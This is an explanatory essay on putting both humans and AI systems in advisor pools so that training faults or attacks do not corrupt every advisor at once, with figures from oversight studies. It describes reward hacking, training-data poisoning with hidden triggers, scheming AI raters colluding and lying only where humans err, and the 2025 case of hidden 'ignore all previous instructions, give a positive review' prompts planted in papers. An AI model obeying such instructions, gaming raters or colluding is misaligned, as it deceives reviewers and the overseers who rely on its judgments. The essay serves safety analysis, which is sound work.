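# Mixing human and AI advisors as a safeguard against shared corruption

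## Advisor pools and how their members can fail together

Nobody can fully specify what a capable AI system should do, so developers rely on judgment. Human raters score a model's answers during training, one model reviews another's code, and an operator approves or refuses an action before an agent takes it. An advisor is any human or AI system whose judgment an agent or a training process relies on, and a rater is an advisor who scores outputs. An advisor pool is all the advisors who answer the same question.

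An agent that defers to its advisors is only as safe as they are. Consulting several advisors adds little safety if they are prone to shared corruption, where one cause, such as a fault in training or an attack, can make them all fail at once. One proposed remedy is to put both humans and AI systems in the pool. The reasoning is that they go wrong for different reasons, so a mixed pool should be more likely to include at least one advisor worth listening to. The proposal depends on whether human and AI errors really differ, what humans can still judge once AI systems surpass them, whether human judgment stays independent of AI, and whom to believe when advisors disagree.

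### Agents that ask for help

The simplest case has a single advisor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience how to collect reward. The agent assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses about how the world works. Before acting, it takes the most probable hypotheses until their probabilities add up to a fixed threshold, say 95%, and rates every plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. Such an agent avoids novelty and would explore very little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a human or a program that the designers already know to be safe. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do, and if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor picks the action.

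The first guarantee is that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero. The second, a safety guarantee, covers events that have never happened. For any such event in a broad, computable class, the designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, it will never be the first to cause the event. They don't need to know how to describe the event. The proof relies on a hypothesis that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. No observation before the event can distinguish this hypothesis from the truth, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering it and assigns a score of zero to every plan that leads to the event.

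The theorem does not cover the steps on which the mentor chooses the action, so the event may happen for the first time on one of them. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge this condition, saying that the agent will probably avoid a catastrophe provided that the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. Because the guarantee covers only unprecedented events, a mentor who causes one also ends the agent's protection against causing it again. However, Cohen and Hutter ask only that the mentor act safely, and people may well avoid a fatal sequence of actions that they would fail to recognise in somebody else's plan.

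*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies an agent that can delegate any action to an advisor. By definition, the advisor never takes a catastrophic action, meaning one that permanently loses some of the achievable value, and takes a nearly optimal action with at least some fixed probability. With such an advisor, the gap between the agent's performance and that of the best possible policy approaches zero as the planning horizon grows. The agent acts alone only when every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor might have taken the same action. It therefore relies on the advisor's behavior to judge which actions are safe, and if the advisor occasionally did something disastrous, the agent would treat that action as safe too.

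Kosoy also allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal remains reliable. In the earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy writes that with a human operator, corruption could mean sabotaging the channel between operator and machine, manipulating the operator, or replacing the operator with someone else. But when such states are allowed, the 2017 result needs an advisor who, while still uncorrupted, never takes a step that leads into corruption. Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for humans. It also makes the model unsuitable for preventing catastrophes with AI, the use she cares about most, because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe.

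In both models the agent learns what is safe from the advisor and has no second source to check the advisor against. The theorems show that the agent is sound if the advisor is, but they give no guarantee when the advisor is unsound.

### From one advisor to a crowd

A builder who cannot vouch for any single advisor may still be fairly confident that a group of several includes a good one. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines ten programs, each about as capable as a human. He suspects that at least one or two will behave helpfully, while the others may be malicious, and he asks how to get useful work out of the group. He tentatively proposes a game in which the programs wager points and argue in front of a human arbiter.

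Christiano agrees that the most important thing to know would be which agents are helpful, so that the rest could be discarded, but he expects it could be very hard to find out. Perhaps none of the ten is reliably helpful in every context, or a helpful one can't easily show that it is. In the meantime, it would be useful to have a procedure that produces helpful behaviour from a group that is only partly helpful.

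Whether a pool contains a good member and whether anyone can tell which member that is are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Christiano assumes that his crowd contains a good member, but nearly all the difficulty remains because someone still has to identify that member.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose reward signal is false in some situations. The agent can recover the true reward if it can check each reading against a source that it knows to be safe. Otherwise, it needs more than 2q sources of which at most q are corrupt, so that the sound ones always win a vote. These sources are situations from which the agent can observe a reward, but the same count applies to advisors. A vote among ten advisors survives four corrupt ones, but Christiano's crowd may contain eight or nine. Everitt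 and colleagues also point out that with no limit on corruption, the agent cannot distinguish a world in which every source is sound from one in which every source is corrupt in a consistent way. Unanimity alone is therefore very little evidence that the advisors are sound.

An advisor can fail by being dishonest, incompetent or manipulated. A dishonest advisor reports something other than what it believes. An incompetent advisor gets the question at hand wrong, often while sincerely believing its answer. An outsider can manipulate an advisor by planting a false belief, by bribing or threatening it, or by intercepting and altering its message. A manipulated advisor may pass any test of sincerity, because it may believe the planted falsehood.

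Researchers usually measure competence by giving humans and models questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. Dishonesty is harder to measure this way because a dishonest advisor can choose when to fail.

### How failures combine

Suppose two advisors answer the same questions, and that they fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The chance that both fail on a randomly drawn question is

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + cov

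where cov is the covariance of their failures: the amount by which they fail together more often, or less often if it is negative, than chance alone predicts. Dividing the covariance by √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)) gives the error correlation φ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

If two advisors each fail on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of questions. If the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5%, and both fail on 5.5% of questions. When the first advisor fails, the second then has a 55% chance of failing too, rather than 10%. A builder who assumed independence would have underestimated the rate of joint failure by a factor of 5.5.

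The formula is elementary probability. Its use for judging redundant systems comes from software engineering, where designers of aircraft controls and reactor protection systems had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions would not share bugs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why writing programs separately does not make their failures independent. They assign each input a difficulty, which is the proportion of all programmers whose program would get that input wrong. If two programmers never communicate, their programs fail independently on any given input, but their failures are correlated over inputs drawn at random, because one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard. The probability that both fail exceeds what independence would give by the variance of difficulty across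 inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with the condition chosen at random. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The gap is small because the difficulty varies little between conditions, but it can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a toy case with five inputs in which a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability of about 0.00003. The actual probability is 0.0037, over a hundred times as high.

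Adding more program versions also helps less than one would expect. For one plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need seventeen versions to push the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. In another of their examples, no number of versions brings the failure rate below five in a million, because at least half of all programmers get some inputs wrong. On inputs where a clear majority would err, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

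*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) then allowed the versions to come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own profile of difficulty, and the covariance between the two profiles is the amount of joint failure beyond what independent versions would show. If what is hard for one method is easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then fails together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report a positive correlation in a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately seeded errors.

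The parallel with advisors is close but inexact. Two AI systems with similar training resemble two programs produced by the same method. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. A human and an AI system look more like the products of two different methods, which is the main statistical reason for mixing them.

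Littlewood and colleagues warn, however, that a second method may be very unlike the first and yet so unreliable that pairing the two is worse than using the better method twice. The same can happen with advisors. In the earlier example of an AI advisor that fails 10% of the time, adding a second such AI with φ at 0.5 leaves joint failure at 5.5%. An independent human who errs 30% of the time lowers it to 3%, but one who errs 60% of the time leaves it at 6%, which is worse than adding the second AI. A partner's value as a safeguard depends only on how often it fails on the questions that the first advisor gets wrong, so a different kind of partner helps only as far as it lowers that rate.

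### Ten AI advisors and one human

Shared corruption is an extreme form of the same problem. Suppose ten AI advisors were trained similarly, and there is a 5% chance that a fault in that training makes them all fail together. Without the fault, each errs independently on 10% of questions. The table shows the chance that every advisor in the pool fails, with and without a human who errs on 30% of questions, independently of the AI advisors.

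| AI advisors in the pool | All AI advisors fail | All AI advisors and the human fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 1.5% |

AI advisors after the third add almost nothing, and a hundred more would leave the figure at 5%. Adding one human cuts it by more than two thirds, even though the human is three times as error-prone as any of the AIs in their ordinary state.

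The result depends mainly on the assumption that the human's errors are independent of the AI fault. The human must err 30% of the time when the fault is present, not just 30% of the time overall. If the faulty AI advisors persuade the human so often that the human fails 90% of the time alongside them, the joint failure rate rises to 4.5%. The rate can also rise without persuasion if the fault appears on hard questions, where humans do badly too. If the human errs on 60% of those questions, the joint failure rate is 3%.

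It also matters whether the 5% is the share of questions on which the AI systems share a blind spot or the chance that training has gone wrong for good. In the second case, the pool is almost always sound in 95 worlds out of 100, and in the other five the human is the only sound advisor on every question. Someone who is right 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting ten questions in a row right, which an average of 1.5% per question doesn't show.

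Deliberate corruption is even worse. The human's 30% error rate is an average over questions, and a dishonest AI system that can predict which questions the human will get wrong can lie only on those. The human is then wrong whenever the AI lies, so including a human does not reduce the 5% risk of a corrupt pool. Researchers could not have detected this problem by measuring error correlation on honest mistakes.

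### Containing the right answer and choosing it

Both examples count the cases in which nobody in the pool is right. Studies that combine human and AI answers count the cases in which at least one advisor is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) divides disagreements by who is right. Opportunity is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong, and risk is the share on which the AI is right and the human wrong. Oracle accuracy is the accuracy of an imaginary chooser that picks a right answer whenever any advisor gives one. For one human and one AI, it equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or the human's accuracy plus the risk. Joint failure is 100% minus oracle accuracy.

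*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for instance, computed an oracle accuracy of 77.8% on 952 test items, 8.9 points above the AI alone. The potential gain comes from 85 items that a majority of the human raters got right and the AI got wrong. Both failed on the other 22.2% of items, where no method of choosing between their answers could give a correct one.

In the example of the ten AI advisors and the human, reaching the 1.5% error rate requires a chooser who always knows which side is right when they disagree, and no real chooser does. If we treat the ten as a bloc and ignore their separate errors, the opportunity (the AIs are wrong and the human is right) is 5% × 70%, or 3.5%, and the risk (the AIs are right and the human is wrong) is 95% × 30%, or 28.5%. When exactly one side is right, it is the human only about one time in nine. Someone who always sides with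 the human in a disagreement has an error rate of 30%, while someone who always sides with the AIs is back at 5%.

A pool needs an aggregation rule to turn several answers into one decision, and the rule determines how much of the opportunity the pool can use. A majority vote adopts the answer that most advisors give. It works well among humans whose mistakes are partly independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, majority voting raised the accuracy of human raters from 75.1% to 80.6%. In the pool of eleven, it is useless against the training fault because the human loses every such vote by ten to one.

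A veto lets any one advisor block an action. Littlewood and colleagues describe reactor protection systems with two separate channels, either of which can shut the plant down on its own. If the human in the example holds a veto over a yes-or-no decision, a bad action gets through only when the human errs as well, which does achieve the 1.5%. But the human also vetoes correct answers from the AI advisors on 28.5% of questions. A reactor operator might accept that, but a software company probably would not.

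Routing uses either the human's or the AI's answer on each item, usually depending on how confident the AI is. The Google DeepMind study calls this hybridisation. Routing avoids both the lost vote and the needless refusals if the AI is less confident on the items it gets wrong. That may well be true of an honest but mistaken AI, but a corrupt AI trying to get its answer accepted has a strong incentive to report high confidence.

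## The case for mixing: humans and AI systems fail for different reasons

Much of the case for keeping humans in the pool of advisors comes from researchers who started at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues expect that oversight will still need humans once AI raters are clearly better. Jain has since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to build a "judge" combining humans and AI, which companies could use to catch unsafe behaviour in their models. He and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, told the Arizona Daily Star that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI, but they don't want to assume so at the outset. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development came to a similar view through medicine. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*,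 people and AI models make systematically different errors, so groups that include both diagnose best.

People who argue for mixing may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a human and an AI system fail on the same questions less often than two AI systems do. A stronger claim is that a mixed pool more often contains a competent advisor, which requires the humans to be right on a fair share of the questions that the AI systems get wrong. The strongest is that a mixed pool still contains an honest advisor when someone is deliberately trying to corrupt the pool.

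Evidence for the modest claims doesn't establish the bold one, because it comes from honest mistakes and an attacker can choose the moment.

### Separate histories

The main reason to expect humans and AI systems to make different errors is that AI advisors often share much of their training. Two copies of one model have identical weights, so a fault in its training affects every copy. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same web text and go through similar fine-tuning. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that training on AI feedback can work when the rater and the model it rates both start from the same parent model. But both may inherit the parent's misconceptions, and the rater will then approve answers it should reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* lists such shared blind spots among the weaknesses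 of AI overseers.

An attacker can also exploit the training data that AI systems share. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning attacks, in which someone plants a trigger in data that web crawlers will later collect. A model trained on that data may behave normally until the trigger appears and then misbehave. If several developers crawl the same pages, one planted trigger could compromise all their models.

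Human raters have no common training run. They went to different schools and learned their facts from different people, and nobody can change them all overnight. But humans and AI systems still share some influences. Language models learn from human writing, including its popular misconceptions, and if a company gives its human and AI raters the same bad guideline, both will apply it. Human and AI errors should therefore overlap less than the errors of two AI systems, but not be independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports this pattern, with an error correlation of 0.41 between humans and models and 0.60 between two models.

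Humans and AI systems have separate histories, which supports the claim that they make different errors. Their separate histories are a weaker reason to expect a human advisor to be competent, because a person can have a history quite unlike any model's and still not know the answer.

### Uneven skills and reward hacking

An argument about capabilities from Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at DeepMind fills part of that gap. They point out that AI ability is uneven, so a model may beat humans at a subject overall and still do unexpectedly badly on particular problems within it. If developers can find those problems, humans can still contribute to solving them.

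*Human-AI Complementarity* gives an example. An AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and got 87.7% right, more than the human raters did even by majority vote. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Routing those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about thirty sentences. The gain is small, but it supports the claim about competence, since the humans were often right where a generally better AI was wrong.

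The team also expects a mixed pool to resist reward hacking, in which a model in training earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so a model can learn to constantly exploit a blind spot that would rarely matter in a random sample of answers. Suppose an AI rater gives high marks to answers with many citations and never checks whether the cited works exist. A model trained on its scores will probably learn to invent citations. A human rater who looks them up blocks that strategy, while the AI rater may catch an error in a long calculation that the human would miss. The model now has to fool both raters to earn a high score dishonestly. Jain similarly told the Arizona Daily Star that a model is less likely to learn to evade its overseers if a human takes part from the beginning.

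This protection depends on how the developer combines the scores. If a high reward requires both raters to approve, the model gains nothing by fooling only one. If the developer averages the two scores, fooling the AI rater alone still raises the reward. Even under the stricter rule, some answers will fool both raters, and the model may find them if training runs long enough. The fact-checking experiment can't show how much a human would help here, because it used a fixed set of sentences and no model was learning from the ratings. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues also suggest that humans may be harder to exploit in general, but they offer no evidence.

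Reward hacking falls somewhere between an honest mistake and an attack, because the model's errors concentrate where its raters are weakest even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The correlation between raters' errors on ordinary answers may therefore overstate how much protection a second rater gives during training.

### Attacks on machines and attacks on people

The claim about honesty under attack needs a different argument. The methods for corrupting an AI system mostly don't work on people, and vice versa. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, list the methods systematically. They start from four things a human overseer needs: enough understanding of the AI system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A bribe changes the overseer's intentions. A threat takes away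 control, because somebody else now directs the overseer's actions. Fatigue also weakens control, and a con artist can trick the overseer into giving up access or believing something false.

None of these methods works in the same way on a neural network, which has no bank account or family and does not get tired. An attacker would instead poison its training data or feed it adversarial inputs, which are altered in ways that a person may not notice but that cause the model to misclassify them. To corrupt a whole mixed pool, the attacker has to succeed at both kinds of attack. Suppose the chance of steering all the AI advisors is 80% and the chance of bribing the one human is 10%. If the two attempts are independent, the attacker has an 8% chance of corrupting everyone. The human may also report the attempted bribe, which could expose the attack on the AI advisors.

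Ditz and colleagues also describe attacks that reach the human through the AI system, which undermine the assumption that the two fail independently. A poisoned model can flood its overseer with trivial notifications and confirmation requests until the overseer is too tired to notice the one that matters. An attacker can alter the explanation that accompanies an AI's output while leaving the output unchanged, so that the overseer trusts a system that only appears transparent. An attacker who intercepts messages between the human and the AI can change what each receives. In each case a single attack can defeat both advisors, so adding a human who relies on the same screen gives little protection. Ditz and colleagues don't estimate how often any of the attacks succeeds, so their list shows that the routes of attack differ but not how much safer a mixed pool is.

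### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

A real case arose in scientific peer review in 2025. Several reviewers read each paper submitted to a conference and recommend whether to accept it, so they form an advisor pool. Reviewers are supposed to be human, but some had begun to hand the work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Some researchers responded by putting text in their papers addressed to the language models.

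Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science, according to The Japan Times. The authors hid the instructions from human readers by using white text or a minuscule font, but a language model processing the file would still read them.

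*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the instructions by type. Ten papers contained an instruction for the model to give a positive review, usually after one to ignore all previous instructions, and two of the ten also contained one not to mention any negatives. Three others contained an instruction to recommend acceptance for the paper's "impactful contributions, methodological rigor, and exceptional novelty". At least one specified which strengths the review should focus on.

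The instructions were discovered because arXiv encourages authors to upload their papers' source files, which anyone can download, while conferences receive a finished PDF. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains that the source files show both the planted sentences and the formatting commands that made them white and tiny. Outsiders who examined the arXiv copy could therefore find instructions that a reviewer reading the PDF would probably have missed.

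The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, learned of the practice after it had chosen its papers for 2025. In ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers called it scientific misconduct. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models, but the organisers held that this did not excuse the authors, just as a ban on accepting bribes does not excuse an author who offers one. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. With the conference about a week away, they judged rejection too severe, so they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board. Under the stricter rules later set out in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, an author who plants such an instruction can lose every paper submitted that year, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it.

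For 2026, ICML's organisers used the same trick. They hid an instruction in every submission telling any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review, so that they could recognise reviews that a model had written. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence of shared corruption among AI advisors, since one line of text affected most of the models tested. It is weaker evidence of how often authors could get a favourable review this way, because inserting a harmless phrase is a small request, and a model might more readily refuse to falsify its verdict.

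A human who reads the paper doesn't receive the hidden instruction, which supports the claim about honesty under attack more directly than any comparison of error rates could. But this protection depends on the human actually reading the paper. A reviewer who pastes the file into a chatbot and submits its answer passes the instruction's effect on to the conference under a human name. The organisers' trap caught 795 reviews from 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. An instruction that works on one model affects all three reviews of a paper if every reviewer uses that model, but not if even one of them reads the paper unaided.

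Human readers can sometimes expose the attack as well as withstand it. NeurIPS, another large conference in the field, planted similar instructions in its 2026 submissions, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how reviewers found them. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey spotted the same text in all four papers she was reviewing. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He assumed that a paper's authors had planted the instructions and at first rejected it, then withdrew his objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. Auer was honest and attentive, and the instructions did not influence him as they would have influenced a model, but he was still wrong at first about who had planted them.

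### Motives and the means of policing them

Corruption may also start inside the pool, without any outsider's involvement. In their argument from trust, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues warn that AI systems may become able to scheme, or secretly work against their overseers, and that a scheming AI rater could sabotage the ratings. It might approve another AI's harmful output because the two have similar aims, or because it expects the other to return the favour. Human raters would have less reason to join in, although an AI could still bribe or deceive them.

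The DeepMind team concedes that humans scheme too. The difference, it argues in *Human-AI Complementarity*, is that people have much more experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions and of guarding against those who abuse that trust. (It adds a separate argument from human values, that only humans can confirm what humans want.)

Peer review is a small example of that experience. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors must disclose financial interests that could bear on their work, and they may not try to identify their reviewers. Reviewers and authors who collude can lose all their submissions, and the organisers may pass offenders' names to other conferences that ask. These rules work because reviewers have careers, reputations and papers of their own to lose. After the 2026 violations, ICML rejected 497 papers that depended on offending reviewers.

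A scheming AI seems hard to deter in the same way. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but that threat may lead a model that cares about its own aims to hide them better. Developers also have only a few years of experience in detecting such behaviour. This is a reason to include humans among the advisors, but the institutions that guard against corrupt officials and reviewers developed in response to dishonest people with human abilities. It is much less certain how well they would protect a human advisor against a highly capable AI trying to win that person over.

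The argument from motives applies only to the claim about honesty. A mixed pool is more likely to include someone with no stake in an AI system's scheme, but that person may be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

### Layers of protection that fail together

All these arguments depend on defence in depth, a principle of safety engineering that Dung and Mai apply to methods for making AI systems safe. Engineers in dangerous industries usually use several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. A common picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where nothing gets through unless the holes line up.

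Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all fail together is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single safeguard. Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour a method that fails when the others don't over one that fails less often but at the same time as the others. The error-prone human in the earlier example was worth adding to the ten AI advisors for the same reason.

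Dung and Mai then examine seven methods for making AI systems safe and ask which of seven conditions could make each method fail. Two of the methods are directly relevant to the choice between human and AI advisors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces or supplements those raters with an AI system that follows human-written rules. The table gives their verdicts on these two methods.

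| Condition | Could human feedback fail? | Could AI feedback fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety | No | No |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems collude with each other | No | Yes |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Yes | Yes |
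| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Yes | Yes |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes |

The columns differ only on collusion. On this analysis, adding human feedback to AI feedback protects against raters that side with the model. This is the DeepMind team's argument from trust. The other five conditions that threaten AI feedback also threaten human feedback. If a model learns early on to behave well only while it is in training, both human and AI raters may see only good behaviour.

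This weakens the case for mixing less than it seems to. The table records only whether a method could fail under some condition, and two methods can fail under the same broad condition at different times. Human feedback breaks down when a model becomes so capable that people can't assess its answers. AI feedback may break down when a new model is suddenly far more capable than the older one that rates it. If progress is fast but steady, human raters could fall behind while each generation of AI could still rate the next. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reached these judgments by reasoning about the methods rather than measuring failures.

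Dung and Mai regard human feedback as safe from collusion between humans and AI because no small group of raters has much influence in ordinary training. That doesn't hold for an agent that asks two or three people to approve its most dangerous actions, because an AI that wanted to corrupt this pool would have to win over only those few.

In Dung and Mai's analysis, other pairs of methods complement each other better than human and AI feedback do. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which should help to expose a model that only pretends to behave well. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, so it does not depend on anyone's ability to rate answers. The only clear way both could fail is if good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations. If Dung and Mai are right,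 a developer who wants safeguards that fail separately may gain more from combining different methods than from changing who supplies the feedback.

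## The case against mixing, and the alternatives its critics prefer

The most common objection to mixed pools, and one with a good deal of evidence behind it, is that if an AI system is right more often than a person, letting the person change its answers may do more harm than good. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI did alone and together. They calculated 370 effect sizes comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), although it clearly did better than people working alone (g = 0.64).

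The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This is a problem for oversight, because developers most need help with AI systems that outperform people.

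Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But newer evidence has not overturned the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. In the October 2026 run, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, with g at −0.35 across 171 effect sizes. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Kahn (2025) gave the popular version of the objection in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, written for Fortune, where he said that AI does best on its own in many areas but that a great deal depends on how people and AI interact.

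### What it takes to beat the AI alone

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what has to happen for a combination to beat both of its members. Suppose the final decision follows the human and the AI whenever they agree. It can then differ from the AI's answer only when they disagree, so the combination beats the AI only if siding with the human corrects more errors than it introduces. In terms of opportunity and risk,

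gain over the AI alone = a × opportunity − b × risk

where a is how often the final decision sides with the human when the human is right and the AI wrong, and b is how often it does so when the AI is right and the human wrong.

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a human 70% of the time, with independent errors, only the human is right in 7% of cases (the opportunity) and only the AI is right in 27% (the risk). To do as well as following the AI alone, the decision-maker must be almost four times as likely to side with the human when the human is right as when the human is wrong. As the AI improves, the opportunity shrinks and the required ratio rises.

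Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In three studies, the combination beat both the clinicians and the AI alone, and in all three the clinicians had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, where the AI had been more accurate, the combination did not beat both. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that clinicians in those four studies lost accuracy mostly by ignoring good advice. They stuck to a wrong answer 1,339 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer only 169 times when the AI was wrong.

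People might use the advice better if they could learn how good it is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which first appeared in December 2025. The current version reports that participants typically answered 30 questions in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. The combination did somewhat better in those conditions (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the difference may have some other cause.

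Even if feedback does help, it is scarce where oversight matters most. A rater who judges a long research plan may not find out for years whether the judgment was right. People also learn from feedback only how an AI has behaved so far. A dishonest AI could give good answers while people are checking and later exploit the trust it has earned.

### Judging separately

A better reply from defenders of mixing is that people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review. The results therefore mostly measure how well people use advice rather than how much information their own judgment adds. A developer can instead collect the two judgments separately and combine them by a fixed rule. The re-analysis describes gains from this approach as well documented, citing *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues,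 2022), which used a statistical model to combine human and machine classifications of images. The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* also used this approach, and its small gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, testing a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree against the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. In the tree, one human and one AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The comparison used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

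But this is an advantage over people with AI advice, and the objection concerns the AI alone. In two-answer tasks like these, the tree is a majority vote among two humans and an AI, so it overrules the AI only when both humans oppose it. If all errors are independent, that pays only if two humans who agree are more likely to be right than the AI. For humans who are each right with probability p and an AI that is right with probability q, the condition is

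(p / (1 − p))² > q / (1 − q)

which gives the following thresholds.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy each human needs for the vote to beat the AI |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

People need only fairly ordinary accuracy to improve on a good AI this way, but they must do better than near-guessing. In the dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, the humans were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If their errors were independent, the vote would be right about 69% of the time, far below the AI alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that the success of such schemes appears to depend on uncorrelated decisions, so humans need to be more accurate if they and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong.

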